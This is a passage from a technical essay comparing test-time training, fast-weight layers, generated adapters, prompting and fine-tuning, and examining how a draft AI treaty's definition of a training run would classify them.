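$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. The backward pass runs through the last quarter of the model's blocks, and only MLP weights in those blocks change. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The updated MLPs can carry information from tokens that attention no longer reaches. When the model writes a long answer, it also trains on its own output, taking a step after each full batch of tokens it generates.

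Ordinary pre-training optimizes weights to work well as they are, whereas TTT-E2E optimizes them to work well after the updates. The resulting weights can be very different. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and encounters two types of document, with losses of $4w^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(w - 9)^2$. The total loss is lowest at $w = 1$. One gradient step on a document, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves $w$ 80% of the way to the best weight for the first type, but only 10% of the way for the second. If the model is always tested after this step, starting at $w = 1$ gives a total loss of 26.1, while the best starting point, about $w = 6.45$, gives 9.3.

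Tandon and colleagues therefore treat every training text as if it were a test. The model updates itself along the text, and an outer training loop adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to reduce the loss along the way. With one token per batch, this is

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $W_{t-1}$ already includes the updates from earlier tokens. The outer loop has to compute gradients of gradients, since each update is itself the result of a gradient. In a toy model without attention, test-time updates to conventionally trained weights barely helped. Weights trained for the updates did almost as well as full attention.

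The main experiments used models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. On the text of books, the largest TTT-E2E model predicted tokens slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and it kept this lead as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models with Gated DeltaNet layers fell behind. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Part of the lead in prediction already appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so it cannot come from anything the updates stored. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the model's starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead, since updates will adapt them to later text.

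TTT-E2E was poor at recalling details. In a test that hides a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, it scored 0.06, while a transformer with full attention scored 0.99. A transformer with the same 8,000-token window as TTT-E2E but no weight updates during the test scored 0.07. The window covers about 6% of the text, so both models probably found the key only when it was inside the window. Tandon and colleagues attribute the failure to compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant.

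Outer-loop training is also slow. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it took 3.4 times as long as training a transformer with full attention. The updates made while answering can run on the standard software and hardware for training ordinary transformers.

A method that works on existing models would avoid the special pre-training, but updating all the weights takes a lot of computation. It changes the key and value of every token, which makes the KV cache useless, so the model has to process the whole text again for each step. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one full-parameter step over $T$ tokens takes as many operations as generating about $1.2 \times T$ tokens, or 120,000 tokens for a text of 100,000. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but its formulas give a multiplier of 1.24 for very long texts if a forward and backward pass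 together take twice as many operations as a forward pass alone. With the more usual factor of three, the multiplier would be about 1.65.

One solution is to update only the query matrices. The model reads the text once and stores its keys and values. It then takes 32 gradient steps, each on a random passage of 128 tokens, and answers using the new query matrices. The stored keys and values don't need to be recomputed because they depend on other matrices.

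Bansal and colleagues chose to update the queries because softmax attention has difficulty singling out one token among many. If the relevant token scores 5 points higher than each of 100 others, it receives 60% of the attention. With 10,000 others, it receives only 1.5%. They prove that a gradient step moves the query towards the relevant key and so increases the token's lead. But the proof uses a loss that directly rewards attention to the relevant token, while the actual procedure trains on next-token prediction in randomly chosen passages, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

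Bansal and colleagues tested Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on two collections of long-text tasks. On questions about code repositories, the largest model scored 30 with the text in its prompt, 44 when it could also write out its reasoning, and 52 with query updates that used about as much compute as that reasoning. Gains on summarisation were smaller. On two synthetic tasks with prompts of 512 tokens, written reasoning worked better than the updates. With 10,000 tokens of code, the 4-billion-parameter model found 20% of the planted bugs after query updates and 10% with reasoning. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise.

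*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) addresses a different problem, the speed of the updates. If the model updates its weights after every token, each gradient reflects everything read so far, but the GPU has to finish one update before it can start the next. Small batches of about 16 tokens often use less than 5% of the hardware's capacity. An earlier chunk-wise method uses the weights from the start of a chunk to compute the gradients for hundreds of tokens at once, then combines them into one update. This is fast but blurs the differences between tokens.

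The newer method also computes all the gradients from the starting weights, but each token keeps its own learning rate, momentum and decay. Momentum carries part of one update over into the next, and decay shrinks the old weights. Because none of the gradients depends on the intermediate weights, the model can calculate the final weights directly. For two tokens without momentum, they are

$$W_2 = \gamma_1\gamma_2W_0 + \gamma_2\eta_1G_1 + \eta_2G_2$$

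where $G_t$ is the negative gradient for token $t$, $\eta_t$ its learning rate and $\gamma_t$ its decay factor. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters matched other test-time training methods at language modelling. In a pass-key test, they were still more than 90% accurate on texts eight times as long as those in training. Updated weights can therefore support the kind of recall at which TTT-E2E failed, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

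### Adapters from a single forward pass

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a stored weight matrix $W$, giving $W + \alpha BA$, where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter contains only 65,536. Engineers usually find the adapter's numbers by fine-tuning, but a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's weights, can produce them directly from a document.

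*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps. First, the frozen language model processes the document, and the system collects the activations from each layer. The hypernetwork then converts each layer's activations into that layer's two thin matrices. Finally, the system attaches the matrices to the model's MLPs, and the model answers questions without the document in its prompt. For a long document, the hypernetwork processes one chunk at a time and stacks the resulting matrices, which is equivalent to adding the products $BA$ for all the chunks.

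The conversion uses no gradients, but training the hypernetwork does. For each training document, the original model answers questions with the document in its prompt, and the adapted model predicts the same answers without it. Backpropagation then changes the hypernetwork to bring the two models' next-token probabilities closer together, while the language model stays fixed. Researchers call this kind of training context distillation. They can also distill each document separately, but that requires new questions and a new series of training steps for each one. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains the hypernetwork once, over many documents.

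The main experiments used Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and a hypernetwork with 309 million. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted model achieved 82.5% of the original model's score with the passage in its prompt. Producing the adapter took less than a second. In a separate test, the system had to store a four-digit number from a long text. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although the language model can process only 8,000 at a time and the hypernetwork was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. This test was easy because training had used the same kind of hidden number and the adapter had little else to store.

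Each layer's adapter in Doc-to-LoRA depends only on activations from earlier layers, the same limitation that Deutch and colleagues pointed out in ordinary forward passes. SHINE (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two stages. The language model first reads the document together with some extra memory tokens. A small transformer then processes the memory tokens' activations from all layers together, so information from late layers can influence the adapters for early ones. Liu and colleagues compare this flow to backpropagation, but the two are alike only in that late layers can affect early ones, since SHINE computes no gradient when it produces an adapter. They trained SHINE on 6 billion tokens of text, then on question-answering data.

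In October 2026, Zhong, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and several universities presented a similar generator, CLIK, in *Encode Once, Answer Many*. It produces an adapter once per document, which the model can then use for any number of questions, including follow-up questions in a conversation. CLIK answered questions about documents better than earlier generators but worse than a model that could read the text.

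Another project from that month, *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), generates adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Earlier systems had stopped at 14 billion. To keep costs down, the team trained most of the hypernetwork on small language models and then fitted new input and output layers for the large one. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's first choice for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without the adapter. The only instruction in the prompt was three words long. However, the test was easier than writing an answer from start to finish, because it supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, so a mistake could not lead to further mistakes.

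In November, Wen, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (*vSFT*, 2026) turned document adapters into a way for agents to learn from failure. An agent here is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps. The agent attempts a task, and if it fails, a supervisor, which can be a stronger model or the agent itself, writes feedback on what went wrong. A hypernetwork converts the instructions, examples and recent feedback into a new adapter, which changes the agent's weights before it tries again. These attempts involve no backpropagation.

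Wen and colleagues tested a Qwen3 agent with 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They report success rates 13.9% and 18.2% higher than those of Reflexion, which puts feedback in the prompt rather than the weights. Their agent also beat an agent trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, by 8.7% and 4.8%. The comparison with Reflexion is more informative here because both methods let the agent learn from written feedback between attempts. It suggests that moving feedback into the weights can make an agent follow it more reliably, at least for a small model on two simulated tasks.

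After every failure, the system computes a new adapter from the accumulated written feedback. This changes the agent's weights, but the changes do not build up, because each adapter replaces the last and the hypernetwork always starts from the same frozen model.

### How long the changes last

| Method | What changes | When | How | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, delta rule | A matrix in each such layer | At every token | Matrix arithmetic within the forward pass | A new text starts with an empty matrix |
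| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | About every 1,000 tokens | Forward and backward pass | A new text starts from the original weights |
| Query-only training | Query matrices | After reading the text, before answering | 32 steps of gradient descent | The change serves one text |
| Document adapters | Extra weights beside the frozen model | Once per document | Forward pass through a hypernetwork | The operator can store and reuse the adapter |
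| vSFT | Extra weights beside the frozen model | Before each attempt | Forward pass through a hypernetwork | The next adapter replaces it, unless the operator merges it into a lasting one |

The designers choose to discard the change, because an operator could save any of these weights to disk. In the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model, the updates affect about 88 million parameters, so the server would need a separate copy of those parameters for each customer whose text it is still processing. Saving them might improve performance in some settings. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot controller that trained on its own video stream and improved much more when it did not reset its weights between predictions.

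Adapters are easier to keep because they are small and separate from the model. Devine and colleagues proposed generating them in advance and loading the right one when a question arrives. Wen and colleagues merged adapters from individual tasks into a single lasting change, which also helped the agent on new tasks. Once the hypernetwork is trained, an agent could therefore acquire permanent changes from its own failures without a backward pass.

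Fast weights have come closest to ordinary use. Tandon and colleagues name Kimi Linear, a language model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a large-scale test of the Gated DeltaNet approach. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's research system for proving mathematical theorems, used test-time training to reach the silver-medal standard of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, it generated easier variants and trained on them with reinforcement learning. It worked on only a handful of problems and did not serve the public. None of these papers on test-time training or generated adapters documents a deployed product that uses either method, and Devine and colleagues describe commercial use only as an aim.

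## Which differences between inference and learning remain

A server that takes gradient steps on a customer's text while answering is running a model and training one at the same time. Together with the research on in-context learning, such systems suggest an argument that the line between inference and training has gone:

1. Some forward passes optimize something on the data in the prompt.
2. Deployed models do this.
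3. Optimizing on data is what makes training training.
4. Inference and training therefore do not differ in kind.

The claim that a forward pass can perform optimization is well supported. Von Oswald and colleagues trained an attention layer that closely matched a gradient step, and delta-rule layers are designed to take such steps. The theorem of Dherin and colleagues doesn't add support for this claim, because the hardware never computes the weight patches it describes. The main objection is to the word "optimize", since a single gradient step from zero weights is also kernel smoothing. This objection is weaker when there are several layers.

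The claim about deployed models is much weaker. Its best example is Kimi Linear, but the gradient steps in that model's fast-weight layers improve recall, which is not the task the user set. For ordinary transformers trained on text, Deutch and colleagues undermined the main internal evidence, and the equivalence with gradient descent remains an open hypothesis. Even if someone proved that hypothesis, the conclusion would still depend on the definition of training, which experiments on transformers cannot settle.

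### Whether optimizing on data amounts to training

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) makes an ambitious case that it does. Let $x$ be the input to a layer and $\delta$ the error signal the layer receives in the backward pass. A gradient step changes the layer's weights by $-\eta\,\delta x^T$, while for each token, linear attention adds $vk^T$ to its fast-weight matrix. If we call $-\eta\,\delta$ the value and $x$ the key, the two formulas are identical. On this view, training associates inputs with errors in the same way that a fast-weight layer associates keys with values.

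Behrouz and colleagues describe a model as a set of nested optimization problems, each with its own data and its own rate of updating. A standard transformer has only the two extreme rates, because attention adapts to every token and the MLP weights never change after training. They treat pre-training as another case of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. They take their definitions from neuropsychology, where memory is "a neural update caused by an input" and learning is the process of acquiring useful memory. A forward pass that fits a model to the examples in a prompt meets that definition of learning, even if the stored weights don't change.

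*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) is more cautious, and points out that a model can deduce an answer from examples without explicitly encoding them. According to the paper, the process still fits the definition of learning mathematically, but a full account of it needs experiments.

However, learning in this broad sense is common in programs that nobody trains. Consider a short program that fits a straight line to whatever points a user types in. It picks the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$ that give the smallest total squared error:

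$$(\hat a, \hat b) = \arg\min_{a,\,b}\,\sum_i (y_i - a - bx_i)^2$$

One user enters the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6). The best-fitting line has an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 2.5, so the program predicts 8 for an input of 3. The next user enters (0, 4), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The best-fitting line is now $4 - x$, and the prediction for 3 is 1. The program has optimized on data twice, but nobody has trained it. Its code hasn't changed, and if the first user enters the same points again after a million other users, it will still predict 8.

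A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the program trained the line, which is a model with two parameters, but the program itself did not change. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the transformer's stored weights correspond to the program's code and the implicit weight corresponds to the slope. If deployed language models work this way, their forward passes train small temporary models, but it does not follow that the passes train the language models themselves.

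The script that an engineer runs to fine-tune a language model is also a fixed program. It optimizes on whatever data it receives and does not itself change, yet people call running it training because it produces a large model with new weights that people can use. So a program staying fixed does not show that running it is harmless or that it trains nothing of interest. If a forward pass ever fitted an inner model big enough to matter on its own, the fact that the outer weights had not changed would be a technicality. The inner models in the regression experiments, however, were mostly linear functions with 20 weights or fewer.

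Changing a model does not require optimization on the new data either. Doc-to-LoRA takes no gradient step on a customer's document, yet the operator can keep the resulting adapter for years. We therefore learn little about whether a process leaves a given model changed by asking whether it optimizes on data.

### A blurred line and its clear cases

Behrouz and colleagues see no "clear distinction between training and test time" for models as they describe them, only periods when the model receives information and periods when it doesn't. They want designers to abandon the separate phases, and they built an architecture called Hope with parts that update at rates between the transformer's two extremes.

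Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give a different reason for treating the two together. They describe older statistical methods and prompting alike as ways of turning a context $c$ into adapted parameters $\theta(c)$. For models with a squared loss, fixed features and a linear output, they prove that adapting the parameters explicitly and adapting implicitly are both equivalent to one regression on the input and the context together. A small case shows why. Suppose a model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight of $2 + 3c$. Its output is

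$$(2 + 3c)\,x = 2x + 3\,(cx)$$

In the equation $(2 + 3c)x = 2x + 3(cx)$, the left side describes a model whose weight changes with the context $c$, from 2 when $c$ is 0 to 5 when $c$ is 1. The right side describes a model with fixed weights of 2 and 3 that reads the context as part of its input. The outputs are the same, so in this case "changing the model" and "giving it more input" describe the same function.

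Some differences between inference and learning remain despite the equation. The 2 and the 3 appear on both sides and come from fitting the model to earlier data. The context produces the 5 but doesn't change the 2 or the 3. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, because their features are not fixed and their output is not linear.

A more general problem with the argument is that a boundary with unclear cases can still have clear ones on both sides. Pasting six labelled reviews into a prompt is clearly using a model, and running gradient descent over trillions of tokens to produce a new one is clearly training. Test-time training falls somewhere in between. A defender could answer that these cases differ only in degree, and that the argument denied only a difference in kind. That may be right, but differences of degree can matter a great deal, so the conclusion would be much less significant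 than it sounded.

Behrouz and colleagues themselves describe a large difference between inference and learning in today's models. They compare a deployed language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. Nothing in the context changes the MLP weights. They attribute the split between training and use to designers cutting off the flow of knowledge from the fast-changing parts of a model to the slow-changing ones. They are right that designers could restore this flow. A new design may remove some of the differences that the split now produces and leave others, which is a reason to ask about each one separately.

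### What changes, for how long and for whom

The difference usually cited is that training changes a model's weights and inference does not. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this difference using the two loops from the GPT-3 paper, of which only the outer one changes weights or biases. The distinction works well for an ordinary transformer, because its weights and activations are stored in separate parts of memory.

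The distinction between weights and activations works less well once a network contains fast weights. Linear attention gives the same output whether the software keeps a list of keys and values or adds their products into the matrix $S$, but the layer appears to read activations in the first case and rewrite weights in the second. Because the distinction changes with the programmer's choice of data structure, it is a weak basis for separating inference from learning. Behrouz and colleagues widen the term "parameters" further to include the hidden state of a recurrent network and the running averages that an optimizer keeps.

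A more consistent test is whether the change affects numbers that training had set before the text arrived. The matrix $S$ starts at zero for each text, so deleting it loses only what the layer took from that text. TTT-E2E overwrites MLP weights that came from pre-training, so the server needs a copy of the originals to undo the change. Adapters are still hard to classify under this test, because their numbers are new and the old weights stay frozen, but the model computes with $W + \alpha BA$, exactly as if someone had edited $W$.

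Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning because what the model gains disappears with the context. Their criterion is persistence, which does separate a few-shot prompt from fine-tuning. But a service can make the effects of a prompt persist without changing any weights. For example, an assistant might write "the customer is vegetarian and lives in Leeds" in a file and read the file at the start of every later conversation. Or the operator might save the KV cache to disk, so that the model can resume a month later with every key and value from the earlier conversation. In both cases the earlier session affects the later one, though few people would say the operator had trained the model.

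Training also doesn't have to produce a lasting result. A company that fine-tunes a model for a week and deletes the result an hour later has still trained a model. So persistence is neither necessary nor sufficient for training in the everyday sense. It matters in practice because effects can build up only if something carries them forward. Even a stored change may not accumulate, as with the replaceable adapters in vSFT.

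Fine-tuning also has a wider reach than a prompt. It affects every answer the altered copy gives, to any user and on any subject, including subjects its engineers never considered, while a prompt affects only the conversation that contains it. An operator can put the same text at the start of everyone's conversation, but the text, or a cache made from it, has to be present every time.

Fine-tuning must fix a single set of weights before anyone asks a question, whereas a model with the text in its prompt can still draw on that text once the question arrives. This difference remains even when the two methods are meant to produce the same behaviour. An exact weight patch for a prompt generally has to change with every token, and the fixed dictionary patches of Mazzawi and colleagues worked poorly on reworded questions.

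### How much each can absorb

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and prompting to an open-book one. The context window limits how much material a prompt can hold, but context windows grew quickly after GPT-3. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by 2024 several groups had found that hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt could still improve results on hard tasks. These findings raised the possibility that a long enough prompt could do everything that fine-tuning does.

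In April 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning using invented languages, which could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. Each language has a grammar that expands a starting symbol through several levels of rules until only basic symbols, such as the digits 1 to 9, remain. For instance, one low-level symbol becomes either "9 8 7" or "8 7", with equal probability. The researchers tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model the same finished strings, without the rules, either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt.

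Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the model assigned a lower loss to correct strings than to strings with a single mistake. Comparing the losses from prompting and fine-tuning directly would have been unfair, because the two methods change a model's predictions in different ways. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random correct string above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

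With enough training strings, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. For prompting, the models were compared on at most 32 strings, the most that would fit in every model's context window, and the family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. The prompting and fine-tuning scores are not directly comparable because the numbers of strings differ. But fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same strings, and its lead grew as the number of strings rose. Prompting came close in only a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

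Repetition widened the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned on the data for up to 50 passes and picked the best stopping point. Repeating the examples in a prompt made results worse, apparently because the copies took up space that new strings could have used. Prompting also depended heavily on which symbols the strings used. It did worst with tokens that were rare in a model's pre-training data, even though the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning did much better with those tokens.

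The study excluded large models and instruction-tuned models, so its results may understate what prompting can do in current systems. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to do better with both methods, and fine-tuning to still perform better than prompting. They did not test this, and fine-tuning already scored nearly perfectly on these languages, so it has little room to improve on them.

Training with a larger context window can also reduce how much a model stores in its weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, argue that training puts less pressure on a model to store useful information when that information is already in the context. They trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books, changing only the length of the window. Scores on general language tests and on questions without supporting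 text rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. The models with longer windows had used more computation, so a lack of computation cannot explain the decline.

Books give little control over how useful the context is, so Uzunoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt contained eight documents, and either none, four or all eight were on the question's subject. Models trained on prompts with eight relevant documents did better when a test prompt contained helpful documents but worse when it contained no documents, and misleading documents more often led them to wrong answers.

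The location of the training changes matched this behaviour. With relevant documents in the prompt, gradients in the MLPs shrank relative to those in attention, significantly so in 19 of 20 combinations of model and subject. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained only the MLPs, the models performed better without documents. Training only attention made the models better at using helpful documents but also easier to mislead.

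They also prove a result about the minimum information that the weights must hold. Suppose a model will face one of eight equally likely rules. Without examples, its weights must contain three bits to identify the rule, since $2^3 = 8$. If every prompt contains examples that identify the rule, the weights don't need those three bits, as long as they contain a general method for inferring the rule from the examples. More context can never raise the minimum, because a model can always ignore the extra text.

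The theorem shows only that a model could store less, and training does not always produce a model that does. In tests on small synthetic tasks, longer prompts made models more dependent on examples for operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic. All these experiments vary the context during training, so they don't compare prompting with fine-tuning directly. But they show that context and weights can hold the same information, and that removing the context reveals how much of it the weights contain.

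In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar trade-off during fine-tuning. They trained four open models, mainly on translation, with up to five translated examples in each prompt. At intervals, they compared a model's output when its prompt contained random examples with its output when the prompt contained none, and treated similarity between the two as a sign that the model was relying on its weights. They also measured how closely the model followed a near-copy of the test sentence in its prompt. When the training examples were random, the models came to rely more on their weights and less on the prompt. When the examples closely resembled the target, the models learned less in their weights and copied more from the prompt. Training on a mixture of random and similar examples preserved both abilities.

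The measure of reliance on weights doesn't account for whether the translation is right, so a model that ignored its prompt and translated badly would score well. The accuracy results support the same conclusion, however. Models trained with random examples gained almost nothing from a closely related example, and models trained with similar examples tended to do worse when no similar example was available.

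### How each generalizes

If prompting a model were equivalent to fine-tuning it, the model should be able to draw the same conclusions from the same data either way. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One experiment used 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities. The training text might name Daphne Barrington first and then say that she directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name from four options.

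The model was right almost every time when its prompt contained all the descriptions, but almost never after fine-tuning on them. Guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did far worse because it always favored names that had come at the end of a training example, and these were wrong. Its score therefore reflects this strong bias as well as a failure to learn the reversed fact.

Other tests gave smaller differences. For 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting still beat fine-tuning at reversals, but by less, and its advantage was clearer on syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues then built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense, and spread the facts over 2,200 short documents. Prompting was moderately better overall, although the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because it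 could also infer them from related facts. When the only information about a category was the larger group it belonged to, neither method did well.

These experiments also suggest limits on how much a model can learn from a prompt. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because long contexts caused interference. In a preliminary test with an invented procedure for transforming formulas, prompting worked better than fine-tuning with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting was worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

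Lampinen and colleagues found a way to repair the gap in generalization. They put the training data in the model's context, asked the model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and then fine-tuned it on the enlarged set. The fine-tuned model did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals, and better on many of the other tests. Weights can evidently hold the reversed facts, but ordinary fine-tuning did not put them there because they were not in the training text.

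The celebrity result is strong evidence against treating the prompt as ordinary fine-tuning, since one method almost completely succeeded on the same data where the other almost completely failed. It is not evidence against the possibility that a forward pass fits a small inner model. Lampinen and colleagues accept that in-context learning can approximate gradient descent where that is the best thing to do. They tested only Gemini 1.5 models, now well out of date, and suggest that the nonsense words may have made some tests harder for prompting.

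Ghosh and colleagues seem to contradict this result, since they found that fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. But the two studies measured different abilities. Many passes over many samples help a model continue a pattern, while having the text in context helps it reverse a fact or combine two facts. When Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar after training, the two methods did about equally well, and both could handle only the language closest to the original. Fine-tuning transferred better on ordinary English sentences, but they suspect that the models had already seen some of that data.

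They also compared which strings were hard for each method. The two sets of losses were positively correlated, but the correlation was below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples rose, so the methods resemble each other most when neither has learned much. The correlation would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between two separate fine-tuning runs, since Shen and colleagues found that such runs can also disagree.

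Generalization is therefore a poor way to distinguish inference from learning. Whether in-context learning or fine-tuning generalizes better depends on the task, the model and the number of examples, and engineers can close the gap by rewriting the training data. Capacity is a somewhat better criterion, because fine-tuning can make many passes over data too large to fit in a prompt, but this difference shrinks as context windows grow.

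### Six cases compared

The table describes each case as engineers normally set it up. A different setup could change several entries. For instance, an operator could save a fast-weight matrix that the software would otherwise discard. None of the comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning tested fast weights or test-time training, so the table leaves open how they generalize.

A few-shot prompt and ordinary fine-tuning differ in every column of the table. The cases in between cannot be ranked in a single order, because saved notes last and can serve many users without changing any weights, while test-time training changes pre-trained weights and then discards the changes. A stored adapter is closest to fine-tuning, even though it is produced without a backward pass.

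| Case | Alters trained weights? | Lasts beyond the session? | Serves other queries and users? | How much it can absorb | How it generalizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | No | No | Only within its own conversation | What fits in the window | Flexible with stated facts, but varies by model |
| Saved notes or saved KV cache | No | Yes | Yes, wherever the operator loads them | Storage can grow, but each answer can use only what fits in the window | Like a prompt, once loaded |
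| Fast-weight layer | No, it fills a matrix that starts empty | No | Only within its own text | Text of any length, in a matrix of fixed size | Open |
| Test-time training, then discarded | Yes, in a temporary copy | No | Only for the same text | Text beyond the attention window, with loss of detail | Open |
| Generated adapter, stored | Adds new weights beside them | Yes | Yes, wherever the operator loads it | One or more documents, with loss of detail | Answers new questions about a document, but less well than a model that reads it |
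| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone who uses that copy | Far more than a prompt, over many passes | Strong on more of the same, weak on reversals unless the data state them |

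## How definitions of training in treaties and laws classify these cases

In borderline cases, an inspector or a court still has to decide whether an operator was training a model, and the answer depends on the wording of the definition. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines training in one sentence that covers much more than backward passes. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly listed which computation counts towards a threshold and left training undefined.

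### What the draft agreement calls a training run

Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Scher and colleagues give as examples pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play, and large searches over a model's settings if the searches update its parameters. They describe parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", such as weights and biases.

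The phrase "other search/learning methods" means that the draft's definition of a training run includes methods that improve a model without a backward pass. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6, which gives a loss of 8. An engineer could run a forward pass with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and get losses of 12.5 and 4.5. Keeping 1.5 and repeating the search from there would eventually bring the weight close to 3. This would be a very slow way to train a large network, but a treaty that prohibited only backward passes would allow it at any scale.

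What the operator then has to do depends on the number of operations.

| Size of the run | Consequence under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Above 10²² FLOP | The state reports the code, the data and the expected compute in advance. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Prohibited |
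| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, for any run | Prohibited |

The draft lets anyone own up to sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. Sixteen would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on post-training is stricter because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

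Their wording covers more than that purpose requires. Post-training includes every training run after a model's pre-training, so the lower limit also seems to apply to new models. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with approval, using 5 × 10²³ operations, and then wants to fine-tune it with another 2 × 10²³. Read literally, the draft prohibits the fine-tuning, although it would have allowed a single pre-training run of 7 × 10²³. The commentary suggests that Scher and colleagues did not intend this.

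Mistakes in classification could be serious because, under the draft, an operator who develops AI beyond these limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. That presumption would apply even if the operator crossed a limit only because an inspector read "training" broadly.

### Where the draft excludes prompting

The definitions mention prompting once, in the definition of "methods used to create frontier models" rather than in connection with training runs. That definition covers architectures, optimizers, data generation, training algorithms and much else, but excludes methods "that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting".

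Another version of the treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its *Article II* contains the same two definitions, and its *Article VIII* restricts research that improves the methods used to create frontier models. The purpose of the exclusion is therefore to keep better prompting techniques out of this restriction, and it does not directly affect the compute limits. In the November 2025 draft, Article VIII drops the defined phrase and restricts improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems".

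A lawyer could still use the exclusion as evidence of what the drafters meant by "parameters". They evidently thought that a prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged, and the word presumably has the same meaning a few definitions earlier. The opposing lawyer could reply that the drafters exempted prompting in one definition and chose not to in the other. The first argument seems better, because the phrase "such as prompting" describes what prompting is and does not create a special exemption for it. An explicit exclusion in the earlier definition would have avoided the dispute.

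The website's version also distinguishes inventing a system from using it. Architectures are among the methods used to create frontier models, so designing a better fast-weight layer could count as restricted research even if running one does not count as training.

### Three tests and six cases

A mechanism-based definition could use any of three tests. A backward-pass test counts a computation as training if it includes a backward pass through the model. A weight-change test counts it as training if it changes the stored weights. An optimization test, which the draft uses, counts it as training if it optimizes parameters by any method.

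| Case | Backward pass? | Stored weights change? | Parameters optimized by any method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | No | No | No, unless activations count as parameters |
| Saved notes or saved KV cache | No | No | No, unless the notes or the cache count as parameters |
| Fast-weight layer | No | No, only a temporary matrix changes | Doubtful, and strongest for layers that use the delta rule |
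| Test-time training, then discarded | Yes | Yes, in a temporary copy | Yes |
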